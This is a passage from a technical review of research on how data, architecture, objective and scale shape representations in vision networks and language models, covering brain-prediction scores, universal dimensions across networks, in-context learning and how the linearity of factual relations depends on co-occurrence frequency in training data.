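Raugel and colleagues used far more brain data, including responses from eight people who each saw 10,000 photographs. They varied model size, the amount of training, and the type of image within DINOv3, a single family of self-supervised transformers. All three affected how well the networks predicted brain activity.

The effect of size was reliable but small. The average score was 0.096 for a network with 21 million parameters, 0.101 with 86 million, 0.105 with 300 million and 0.107 with 1.1 billion, so a fiftyfold increase in parameters added about 0.01. But the 0.09 reported for the seven-billion-parameter network is lower than all four. Either the averages cover different sets of voxels or the trend doesn't continue to that size.

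The amount of training had a larger effect, but this means the number of training steps, not the number of different images. The largest network reached half its final score after about 2% of its training. Scores for early visual areas reached their halfway point first and those for regions of the prefrontal cortex last, so relying on a short training run would lead to an underestimate of what more training adds in the prefrontal regions.

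To test the effect of image type, the team compared the three matched networks, trained on ten million everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. Training on any of the three improved the predictions, but everyday photographs gave the best results, even for the first visual area of the cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges. The network trained on photographs also did best on two measures of organisation: whether later layers best predict regions further from that first area, and whether they best predict later moments in the brain's response.

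Unlike Konkle and Alvarez, Raugel and colleagues found a consistent effect of the training images. They had more brain data, but they also compared more extreme image types. Most of Konkle and Alvarez's collections consisted of photographs taken from a human point of view.

### More images, or different ones?

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, separated the number of images from the type more thoroughly. They trained over 600 networks, mostly on random subsets of ImageNet and EcoSet with between one and 300 images per category, and compared them with recordings from monkeys' visual areas. They then fitted curves of the form

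L = E + A·X^(−α),

where L is 1 minus the brain-prediction score, X is the quantity that varies (such as the number of images), and E is the shortfall that would remain however large X became.

According to these curves, making the networks larger while using all the images would raise the score to at most 0.44. Adding images would raise it to 0.48 for ImageNet and 0.50 for EcoSet. The combined match to brain and behaviour would be best if the number of images grew as C^0.7 and the number of parameters as C^0.3, where C is computing power. Ten times the computing power would then mean using about five times as many images and twice as many parameters.

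Architecture mattered mainly when there was little data. Convolutional networks such as ResNets started well ahead of transformers, but with enough images the architectures reached similar scores.

Scores depended on more than the number of images. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k scored about what the curves for ImageNet and EcoSet predicted, but networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, scored lower than the dataset's size would predict. Which of two similar datasets is better can also depend on the measure. EcoSet's ceiling was slightly higher than ImageNet's, even though EcoSet had done worse on human similarity judgments.

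### Dimensions that recur across 162 networks

In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) measured how much networks have in common with one another, rather than comparing them with brains or human judgments. They took most of their 162 models from a pool assembled by Conwell and colleagues, whose work they cite as evidence that data and objective often matter more than architecture for agreement with brains and behaviour.

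A single similarity score doesn't show what two networks share, so Mahner and colleagues first split each representation into parts. They gave every network the same 22,248 photographs from THINGS, twelve for each kind of object, and read the vector z_i for each photograph i from the layer before the output. They then computed the similarity of every two photographs as

S_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²),

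which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The width σ was chosen separately for each network. Finally, they looked for a table W with 50 columns and no negative entries for which WWᵀ came as close as possible to S. Each column is a dimension, a list of how strongly each photograph expresses some property. One dimension might have high values for food, for example, and another for red things.

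A dimension is universal to the extent that it reappears in other networks. The researchers measured the match between two dimensions as the squared cosine between their columns. Suppose one network has a dimension with the values (1, 1, 0, 0) for a terrier, a poodle, a car and a truck. Its match with (1, 0.5, 0, 0) in a second network is 1.5² / (2 × 1.25) = 0.9, and its match with (1, 0, 1, 0) in a third is 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25. For each pair of networks, an algorithm paired all 50 dimensions one to one to maximize the total match. A dimension's universality is its average match across the other 161 networks, adjusted so that chance agreement gives about 0.

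The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same network matched one another at only about 0.84, which is the practical maximum, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of it. Most networks had some highly universal dimensions and some that were nearly unique to them.

People who looked at the photographs with the highest values on each dimension could interpret most of the universal dimensions, and usually described them in terms of meaning, such as animals or food. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal ones. But a dimension's universality was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to the network's own similarity structure, so dimensions that networks don't share can contribute as much as those they do.

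### The matched contrasts

Mahner and colleagues then averaged the 50 scores for each network and compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one factor. In the table, ω² estimates the share of the variation between networks that the factor explains, and g is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The p-values are corrected for the five tests.

| What differed | What stayed the same | Networks | Effect | p |
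|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (four kinds) | ImageNet-1K, classification | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Task (four groups) | ResNet-50, Taskonomy images | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | < 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised objective | ResNet-50, ImageNet images | 10 | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| SimCLR, CLIP or both combined | Transformers, YFCC-15M | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K | Architecture family | 12 | g = −0.18 | > 0.99 |

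Researchers have trained one architecture on many different visual tasks using Taskonomy, a benchmark of indoor scenes. Networks trained on semantic tasks, such as recognising objects, had the most universal dimensions, and networks trained on tasks such as removing noise from an image had the least universal ones.

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality, but their evidence is weaker against some factors than others. For architecture, the uncorrected p-value was about 0.07 (the correction multiplies each p-value by five), and the 95% confidence interval for ω² ran from −0.02 to 0.29. Architecture may therefore explain none of the variation or more than a quarter of it. The estimates for the objective were large in all three contrasts, but two of these contrasts had ten networks or fewer, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

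The evidence on data is harder to interpret. ImageNet-21K has more photographs of the same kind, so the contrast mostly tests the effect of more images and finer labels. In a separate test, Mahner and colleagues compared seven CLIP models with the same architecture and objective, trained on different web datasets, including OpenAI's, two versions of LAION and two versions of MetaCLIP. Their average universality varied significantly less than that of seven networks drawn at random from the whole pool (p = 0.009).

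The random sets, however, mixed architectures and objectives as well as datasets, so one would expect them to vary more. The result shows that switching between these web collections matters less than changing all three at once, but not that it matters less than changing the architecture alone. The collections are also similar, since all consist of captioned images from the web and several draw on Common Crawl.

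Mahner and colleagues attribute the Taskonomy networks' low scores to the narrowness of their tasks, but the training images may also contribute. The averages for the task groups ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 networks. Even the group trained on semantic tasks was far below the median, and all the Taskonomy networks had learned from indoor scenes, unlike most of the pool. Training networks on the same tasks with ImageNet photographs would show how much of the gap comes from the images.

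### Which networks stay alike on new images

The ranking of model pairs by similarity mostly carries over from one set of test images to another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik and colleagues) found that, of the factors examined, the training objective had the strongest effect on how well it carries over. The ranking was most consistent among pairs of self-supervised networks and least consistent among pairs that matched an image-text network with a supervised one. The pattern was broadly the same in a check with six reference networks, a ResNet-50 and a large transformer for each of the three kinds of objective. This check controls for architecture but does not separate the effect of the objective from that of the training data.

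Architecture and training set size had little effect in the main analysis, which excluded networks trained on specialised images. In a smaller comparison that included such networks, Ciernik and colleagues used four convolutional architectures, each with one version trained to classify ImageNet objects and another trained to classify Places365 scenes. Similarities among the scene networks were more consistent across test sets than those among the object networks. They attribute the difference to the scene networks' narrower subject, which leaves fewer ways to solve the task, while ImageNet's variety lets networks rely on different cues.

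That is plausible, but four networks form only six pairs, and a correlation from six points is very uncertain. Greater consistency also doesn't mean greater similarity, because two networks can differ by the same large amount on every test set. The comparison does show that excluding specialised training images can hide an effect of data.

The result also depends on how similarity is measured. When Ciernik and colleagues used a version of CKA that gives most weight to close neighbours, networks trained on ImageNet-21k were more consistent than those trained on the usual ImageNet, the reverse of the main analysis. They attribute this to ImageNet-21k's finer categories, which require networks to represent small differences between similar things.

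### Did the datasets differ enough?

Most of the weak effects of data came from comparisons between similar datasets: ImageNet with its larger version, one web collection with another, or object photographs with a mixture of objects, scenes and faces. The clearest effects came from datasets of faces alone, satellite images or cells. The same pattern appears within Konkle and Alvarez's study, which used the same measure throughout, so it isn't only a result of comparing different studies. But none of these researchers measured how different their datasets were, so it's impossible to say how large a difference is needed for a clear effect.

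Any overall ranking of the three factors has a similar problem. In Raugel and colleagues' study, image type would have looked less important if the alternatives had been Flickr and Instagram photographs, and model size would have looked less important if it had only doubled. "Architecture matters less than data" is a claim about the particular architectures and datasets compared. Someone choosing between two web collections can't infer much from an experiment with satellite images, and finding no difference between two web collections doesn't show that data is unimportant in general.

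Changing a supervised network's dataset also changes part of its objective, because the labels determine what the network has to predict. A difference between datasets therefore isn't always caused by the images themselves. Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, predicted brain data less well than expected, while Konkle and Alvarez found that a similar collection did about as well as ImageNet. The disagreement may be due to the different brain data the two teams used, or to the labels. Gokce and Schrimpf's networks learned to name the type of scene, which depends less on distinguishing the objects in it, whereas Konkle and Alvarez's network was trained without labels.

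### The same score from different features

An average universality score could miss an effect of data even when the datasets are very different. For example, four networks might have two dimensions each. The two trained on one dataset both have a dimension for animals and one for food. The two trained on another dataset both have a dimension for vehicles and one for tools. Every dimension reappears perfectly in one of the three other networks and not at all in the other two, so its universality is 1/3. Both datasets get the same average score, although the data entirely determines which features these networks have.

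Mahner and colleagues' contrasts are therefore evidence of how much a network shares with the rest of the pool, not of which features it shares. Seven CLIP models with nearly equal averages might have the same universal dimensions or partly different ones. The score also depends on the pool. A network trained on satellite images might score low among 162 networks trained mostly on everyday photographs, but much higher among other networks trained on satellite images.

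Conversely, data or objective can change a score without adding or removing a feature. CLIP's rise from 46.7% to 60.6% on the odd-one-out test came from reweighting features that its representation already contained. A brain-prediction score always includes such reweighting, but Mahner and colleagues' similarity measure doesn't. This may be one reason the objective had little effect on brain prediction in Konkle and Alvarez's comparison but large estimated effects on universality. If two objectives lead to similar features with different strengths, a regression can largely undo the difference.

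Mahner and colleagues found that networks with more universal dimensions better predicted both responses in the monkey visual cortex (r = 0.74) and people's odd-one-out choices (r = 0.76). They suggest that universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself, since brains and networks both learn from it. But the monkey recordings, human judgments and universality scores all used THINGS photographs, and most of the networks had trained on photographs of everyday objects. To find out what the data contributes, researchers would need to keep the architecture and objective fixed, match dimensions directly, and check whether two networks trained on the same images share more dimensions than two trained on different images.

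## When does architecture matter more than data?

In the comparisons so far, architecture usually had little effect on how well a vision network matched brains or human judgments. Some findings seem to contradict this. Certain networks resemble the visual cortex before any training, and networks with different architectures can learn different things from the same data.

### Networks with no training

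An untrained network has random connection weights, so anything its representation shares with a brain's must come from the architecture, the test images or the method of comparison. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) reports that an untrained network matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a network trained on objects did, but was worse at matching inferior temporal cortex, a late area that responds to whole objects. In a doctoral thesis, Farahat (2025) also found that convolutional networks with random weights predict early visual areas well if they are complex enough, but not late ones.

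The evidence is mixed on whether architecture or training matters more for matching the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled* reports that an untrained AlexNet matched IT better than trained versions did. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, by Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, compared nine architectures on human responses to 62 object images. All nine predicted IT well after they were trained and their features were reweighted to fit the brain data, so differences in architecture explained little. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025), an untrained AlexNet predicted the ventral pathway, which includes IT, with a correlation of 0.091, compared with 0.180 for a trained one. The untrained score was also about half the trained one in the other two pathways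 tested.

Even in V1, the advantage of untrained networks is doubtful. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained a small convolutional network on 8,000 labelled images 32 pixels wide and compared it with an untrained copy, using brain scans of three people who had seen 720 photographs. For each network, he measured how different its responses to each pair of photographs were, and correlated these differences with the same measurements from V1. The untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022. But the gap disappeared when the networks received the photographs at 32 pixels instead of 224, and brightness alone, a single number per photograph, scored 0.054.

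Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, then traced the untrained network's advantage to a step in the analysis. The average responses of the voxels form a profile shared by all the photographs. If this profile stays in the data, it makes up much of the response pattern for any photograph that evokes a strong response, so two such photographs look alike. The table comparing the photographs then mostly reflects how strongly V1 responded to each one, which depends on contrast, and contains little information about which features V1 responded to. Response strength also dominated the untrained network's table, more than it did the trained network's.

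In a second dataset with eight people, the untrained network was ahead by 0.116 when the profile was left in. Removing the effect of response strength from both tables changed the difference to −0.009. Across 28 distinct ways of analysing the original scans, the untrained network was reliably ahead of the trained one in 5, reliably behind in 9, and indistinguishable from it in 14. A regression that predicted each voxel favoured the trained network in both datasets, although simple maps of brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks. The choice of analysis also reversed the result for four of six standard ImageNet architectures. It's unknown whether the 2016 result has the same cause, but an untrained network's lead in V1 is now weak evidence that architecture matters more than learning.

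Architecture could still have a large effect if someone chose it for that purpose. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an automated search for convolutional architectures that match the brain. With random weights, the resulting networks matched it better than trained classifiers did. The networks hadn't learned from images, but the result still depended on data because the search used brain data to select them. The result also provides little evidence about the differences between architectures in ordinary use.

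Untrained networks also represent images in partly similar ways. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined 20 copies of ResNet-18 with different random weights and found that they all shared some dimensions of their representations. These dimensions arise from passing natural images through layers of random filters, so they depend on the statistics of the test images as well as on convolution.

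### Different features from the same images

Among trained networks, the main evidence for architecture comes from *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (Rajesh, Jacob and Arun, 2024), which tested 32 vision networks for 15 known properties of human perception or of neurons in monkeys. One is mirror confusion, people's tendency to mix up left-right mirror images more easily than upside-down ones. If the distance between a network's vectors for a picture and its upside-down version is 6, and the distance for the left-right version is 4, the effect is (6 − 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.2. A negative value would mean that the network has the opposite tendency.

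Fourteen of the networks had different architectures but were all trained on ImageNet labels. Many of the convolutional networks, but none of the transformers, followed Weber's law, in which the perceived size of a change depends on its proportion to the original. People are more sensitive to an object's overall shape than to its local parts, and only plain vision transformers came close to matching them.

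Training data could change some of these results. Transformers trained on scenes or faces did follow Weber's law. Only networks trained on faces showed the Thatcher effect, in which flipped eyes and mouths are much more noticeable on an upright face than on an upside-down one.

Rajesh and colleagues conclude that architecture had the strongest influence, because networks with similar architectures tended to have similar sets of properties. They measured this with a clustering score, 1 / (1 + D), where D compares the spread within groups with the distance between them. But 26 of the 32 networks were trained on ImageNet, so grouping by dataset puts nearly every architecture into one group. This makes that group look spread out even if data has a large effect.

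Their ranking of the networks allows a more direct comparison. The match score below is 1 / (1 + the total distance from the values measured in brains), with a larger penalty for effects in the wrong direction.

| What varied | Networks | Properties present | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 14 networks trained on ImageNet labels | 5 to 10 | 0.101 to 0.139 |
| Dataset | Plain transformer, objects or scenes | 6 and 9 | 0.131 and 0.138 |
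| Dataset | ResNet-50, objects or scenes | 8 and 8 | 0.127 and 0.128 |
| Dataset | DenseNet-161, objects or scenes | 8 and 7 | 0.135 and 0.122 |
| Training regime | Plain transformer, four regimes | 5 to 7 | 0.092 to 0.136 |
| Training regime | ResNet-50, four regimes | 8 in all | 0.113 to 0.132 |

Properties vary most across architectures, but that row of the table covers 14 networks and the others cover only two or four, so it had more chances to include extreme values. Changing how the plain transformer was trained affected the match score slightly more than switching among all 14 architectures did. Most of that effect came from adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to cause errors. The table omits the face-trained convolutional networks because they used a different architecture, FaceNet. These results are good evidence that architecture affects particular properties,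 but weaker evidence that it matters more than data.

The perceptual test results don't necessarily conflict with the small effects of architecture on brain prediction. If a few units in a transformer follow Weber's law and many don't, the regression behind a brain-prediction score can still give those few most of the weight. The perceptual tests use the network's own distances or activations, with no fitting. They also use controlled pictures that isolate one property, whereas networks can score well on natural photographs for many different reasons.

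Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison of architectures in *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*. They trained networks from scratch on 9,252 microscope images of gastruloids, colonies of human stem cells that organise themselves somewhat like an early embryo, and repeated the experiment with 15,000 images of simulated tumours. Each network had about 2.75 million parameters and compressed an image into 16 numbers. It was trained to use these numbers to reconstruct the image and estimate when in the colony's growth the image was taken.

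Convolutional networks were about as accurate as Fourier neural operators, an architecture more common in physics. A Fourier neural operator breaks an image into waves of different lengths, adjusts the long ones with learned weights and adds them up again, so each output depends on the whole image. To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers shifted the 16 numbers along one direction at a time and reconstructed the image. They also mapped which parts of the image mattered most for the reconstruction. The convolutional networks had learned fine local detail, while the Fourier neural operators had learned smooth, large-scale structure such as the colony's overall form.

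That is roughly what one would expect from a design that works mainly on long waves. The two kinds of network did similarly well on the biological tasks, which is more informative because it means the data and objective hadn't forced them towards the same features. Likewise, more widely spaced convolutions made an ImageNet network better at sketches and worse at dog breeds. Neither result shows that architecture matters more than data, though, because Evarts and colleagues didn't measure how much the features would change with different images.

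### Attention in language models

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compares four language models. Three (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) use causal attention, meaning that each word's representation can use only the words before it. In the encoder of the fourth, FLAN-T5, each word's representation can also use the words after it.

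In the middle layers, CKA between the causal models ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, compared with 0.013 to 0.11 between a causal model and FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that, by this measure, architecture predicted similarity better than training organisation or data source did. The mutual nearest-neighbour scores for the two groups overlapped, ranging from 0.19 to 0.43 between causal models and from 0.10 to 0.40 between a causal model and FLAN-T5.

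The nearest-neighbour result deserves more weight than the CKA result, because a few very large activations can dominate CKA, and in the one pair tested, CKA was far higher before training than after. The sample also can't support the comparison with training organisation, because each of the four models comes from a different one. Only one model lacks causal attention, and it also differs from the others in its training objective and data.

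To test whether one model could use another's representations, Cárdenas Piepereit also trained a small network to translate one model's middle-layer vector for a question into the other's. Between causal models, the translated vector's nearest match among 20 questions was the right one 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, it was right 5% of the time. This fits a split by architecture, but the evidence again depends on a single model.

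In a harder test, he inserted the translated vector into the second model while it was generating text, and checked whether the output moved towards the original question. This worked in 23.3% of trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, and in none when he used the vector for a different question. It never worked from Qwen2 or Phi-3 to Mistral. All three models use causal attention, so the type of attention can't explain the failures.

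### When both are necessary

In-context learning is the ability to learn something new from examples in the input without changing the network's weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigated where this ability comes from by controlling both the training data and the architecture.

The researchers used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth for the network to label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character's class appeared three times among the first eight. Each class kept the same label throughout the standard training, so a network could either memorise the labels or look back at the examples. To find out which it did, the researchers tested it on sequences with two unfamiliar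 characters, randomly labelled 0 and 1. Only a network that used the examples could get more than half of these right.

Transformers learned to use the examples if the training data was bursty and had many classes, each of them rare. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning, and so did giving each character several possible labels. These changes make memorising harder or looking back more useful. At first, networks that used the examples memorised little, and the reverse. Transformers could do both when class frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do:

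p(class of rank r) ∝ 1 / r^α, with α = 1.

With 12,800 classes, the most common one then makes up about 10% of the data and the top ten about 29%. The network could memorise these common classes and still need the examples for the thousands of rare ones.

Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. They matched the transformer in depth, layer width and number of parameters, and were trained on the same bursty sequences with 1,600 classes. Neither kind did better than chance at in-context learning in any run of a broad search over training settings. They were also worse than the transformer at memorising labels, so a preference for memorising doesn't explain the failure.

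A transformer trained on the wrong data failed to learn in context, and so did a recurrent network trained on the right data, so it makes little sense to ask whether data or architecture contributed more here. Some recurrent networks can learn in context, however. Earlier researchers had taught them to do so by changing the labels from one training sequence to the next, which makes memorising the labels useless. Chan and colleagues measured behaviour rather than representations, but their result shows how varying only one factor can mislead, since burstiness would have seemed irrelevant if they had tested only recurrent networks.

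### Is scarce data the reason?

Architecture might matter most when data is scarce. Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes these as hardcoded spatial knowledge, which lets convolutional networks generalise well from small datasets. A transformer has to learn more of this knowledge from examples.

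The best evidence that architecture matters more when data is scarce is Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that convolutional networks predicted brain responses much better than transformers when both had few training images, and about equally well when they had many. Evarts and colleagues found that their transformer did worse than their convolutional and Fourier networks, and they attribute this to the small dataset and the lack of pretraining. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it with more images, and their transformer had only one block.

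Architecture can matter even when data is plentiful. ImageNet has over a million images, yet whether networks trained on it followed Weber's law still depended on their architecture. Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks failed when trained on sequences that were enough for a transformer, and there's no sign that more of the same data would have helped.

The differences in features fit better with the explanation that architecture matters when the training task has several equally good solutions. A network can label ImageNet photographs without following Weber's law, and can evidently classify gastruloids without using fine detail. Scarce data would then be a special case, because a few examples rule out fewer solutions than many examples do. This explanation can't account for the recurrent networks, which did poorly at both memorising and using the examples.

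None of these experiments tests that explanation directly. Gokce and Schrimpf varied both architecture and the number of images, but they didn't compare features across networks. It is therefore unclear whether more data makes the features more alike or only makes the networks perform equally well.

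## How often must a fact appear before a language model represents it simply?

Many seasonal words help a language model learn the circle of months, but an isolated fact gets little help from the rest of the text. Few other words indicate that the capital of Australia is Canberra rather than Sydney, so a model has to learn this mostly from passages that mention both Australia and Canberra. Even so, models represent some kinds of fact simply. For example, a single formula leads from any country to its capital. Whether such a formula exists seems to depend partly on how often the facts appear in the training text.

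### One matrix and one offset

A relation links a subject to an object, as "capital of" links France to Paris. Let s be the model's vector for the subject, read from a middle layer at the last token of the name (a token is a word or a piece of one). Let o be the late-layer vector from which the model predicts the next token. The relation is linear if one matrix W and one offset b give

o ≈ Ws + b

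for every subject. The matrix can pick out the part of a country's vector that identifies its capital and ignore the parts for its language and currency.

A transformer's computation from s to o is nonlinear, so there may be no such formula. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for one by using derivatives. Write F(s) for the model's computation from s to o in a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the". Its Jacobian J(s) is a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. From eight example subjects s_i, they computed

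W = average of J(s_i) and b = average of [F(s_i) − J(s_i)s_i].

Averaging the straight-line approximations to F at the eight examples gives a linear relational embedding (LRE). This involves no training, although the researchers multiplied W by a constant (2.25 for the language model GPT-J) because the plain average underestimated how much o changes.

The LRE is accurate for new subjects only if F is nearly linear over the range where their vectors lie. Suppose s is a single number and F(s) = s². The tangents at s = 1 and s = 3 are 2s − 1 and 6s − 9, and their average is 4s − 5. This average gives 3 at s = 2, where the true value is 4, and 15 at s = 5, where the true value is 25.

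Hernandez and colleagues tested each LRE in two ways:

- Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the full model predict the same next token. The comparison is with the model's answer, which may be wrong.
- Causality tests the formula in reverse. GPT-J predicts "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens, with output vectors o and o′. The researchers add W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the vector for Miles Davis and let the model continue from there. The edit succeeds if the model now predicts "guitar", and causality is the share of edits that succeed. (In practice they invert only the strongest directions of W, since the weak ones would swamp the result.)

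The LRE matched the model on a majority of subjects for 48% of the 47 relations tested. It failed on the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness. A model can therefore output a set of facts correctly without representing them in this simple form.

### Counting co-occurrences

There was already a reason to expect word statistics to matter. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) studied word embeddings like those of word2vec, in which a relation is linear if the same offset leads from every subject to its object. Under some assumptions, this requires the quantity

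p(x, y)² / (p(x) p(y))

to be the same for every pair, where p(x) is the frequency of word x and p(x, y) is how often the two words occur together. If "Australia" and "Canberra" are each half as common as "France" and "Paris", they must also occur together half as often. A rare pair can meet this condition as well as a common one. But the theorem describes vectors that fit the statistics perfectly, and doesn't cover how much text a model needs to get there.

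Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They took 25 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues and counted how often about 10,000 subject and object names appeared, separately and together, in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train the OLMo family of large language models. OLMo's developers publish both the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so the researchers could limit each checkpoint's counts to the text it had already received. They counted a co-occurrence whenever both names appeared in the same training sequence, even if the passage didn't state the fact.

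They fitted LREs for two OLMo models at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to about two trillion training tokens, and for the fully trained GPT-J. They relied mainly on causality, because faithfulness can be high when a model predicts the same token for nearly every subject, as early checkpoints tend to do.

The average co-occurrence count of a relation's facts correlated with its causality at r = 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the objects. Above a certain count, average causality exceeded 0.9, which the researchers considered nearly perfectly linear:

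| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

The stage of training made little difference. Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training, were already very likely to be linear, while some rare ones were still not linear at the end. Two thousand co-occurrences is one per 20 million tokens at that early stage but one per billion after two trillion tokens, so the total count seems to have mattered more in these models than the frequency.

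Frequency also correlated with recall, but less strongly (r = 0.74 for OLMo-7B). Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score for the star-constellation relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average.

### Estimating the training data from the model

Many companies release a model but not its training data. If common facts tend to have linear representations, measuring linearity might reveal roughly how often a name appeared in that data. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the probability that the language model assigned to the correct answer, the language model's accuracy, and four measures of LRE quality, including faithfulness and causality.

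For relations left out of the fitting, the forest estimated an object's frequency in OLMo's data to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. The average error on a natural logarithmic scale was 2.1 (a factor of about 8), compared with 4.2 (a factor of about 67) without the LRE measures. Co-occurrence counts were harder to estimate, and the forest did only slightly better than always guessing the average. Its error was 1.9 with the LRE measures and 2.3 without them.

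They then fitted the forest on one model and applied it to another, adjusting for the total amount of training text. These are the shares of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count:

| Estimated count | With LRE measures | Probabilities and accuracy only | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in GPT-J's data | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Objects in OLMo's data | 49% | 41% | 41% |
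| Co-occurrences in GPT-J's data | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrences in OLMo's data | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The standard deviations were between 7 and 17 points, so only the first row shows a clear advantage. Some individual estimates were close. The forest estimated that "Caroline Bright", the name of the actor Will Smith's mother, occurred 59 times in GPT-J's data, and the true count was 48. For "Australia" it estimated 3.0 million, and the true count was 3.6 million. The method can distinguish a name that appears dozens of times from one that appears millions of times, but it is much too coarse to show whether a particular document was in the training data.

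### Is frequency the cause?

Merullo and colleagues measured how common the facts were but didn't vary it, and relations with common facts differ from the rest in other ways. For example, there are far fewer countries than chief executives, and countries are generally better known. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the least linear relations were those whose answers are names of people or companies, and suggested that there may be too many possible answers to encode linearly in one layer. Following one relation through training keeps its subjects and answers fixed as the count rises, but the rest of what the model has learned also changes. With only 25 relations, a few unusual ones could also affect the correlation considerably.

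The thresholds are even less certain. The researchers acknowledge that three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on size, and GPT-J had the lowest threshold although it is slightly smaller than OLMo-7B. The counts also differ in method, because the researchers had to count names in whole documents for GPT-J, which gives slightly higher numbers.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) found a weaker link across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness correlated with co-occurrence at 0.46, with object frequency at 0.57, and with subject frequency at only 0.14. The study isn't a strict replication, because it measured faithfulness instead of causality, counted documents instead of training sequences, and included relations such as guessing someone's religion from a first name. With only 28 relations, the difference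 between 0.46 and 0.57 means little, but the results don't support the earlier finding that co-occurrence matters more than object frequency.

Another measure predicted faithfulness better than any of the counts. Rohweder and colleagues put each subject into the neutral prompt "… is known for", which names no relation, and used averaged Jacobians to calculate how highly the model ranked the relation's answer. This ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B, and at between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. They conclude that a relation is more linear the more readily its subjects evoke the answers. Frequency could still be the underlying cause, since a name that often appears beside another is likely to evoke it.

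They also found problems with the scores. The usual tests check only the first token of an answer, and the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they had studied. A formula that always gives "University" would agree with the model for most of these people without containing any information about them. Two relations about presidents and years at first had perfect faithfulness because the formula and the model both predicted the space before the number. Correcting for this lowered the scores to 0.74 and 0.79.

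One of their side experiments compares common and rare facts within the same relation, which avoids most of the differences between relations. OLMo-3-7B knew the capitals of all 22 countries in the test. The LRE gave the right capital for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 added countries, which appear less often in text. It gave Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast. Frequency would explain these results, but with so few countries the gap could be chance.

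### Experiments that set the frequency

Researchers can test causation by writing the facts themselves and controlling how often they appear. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes one such experiment on recall. Chang and colleagues inserted fictional facts during training and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised the probability a little, and the gain gradually faded unless the fact appeared again.

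Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed biographies of invented people with ordinary web text in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). Each biography contained five randomly chosen facts, such as a birth city and an employer, so a model could learn them only from these passages. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost none of the facts when the biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when the biographies made up 40%.

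Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing from 320,000 biographies after training on each one about 3,000 times, even though the biographies made up 20% of its training text.

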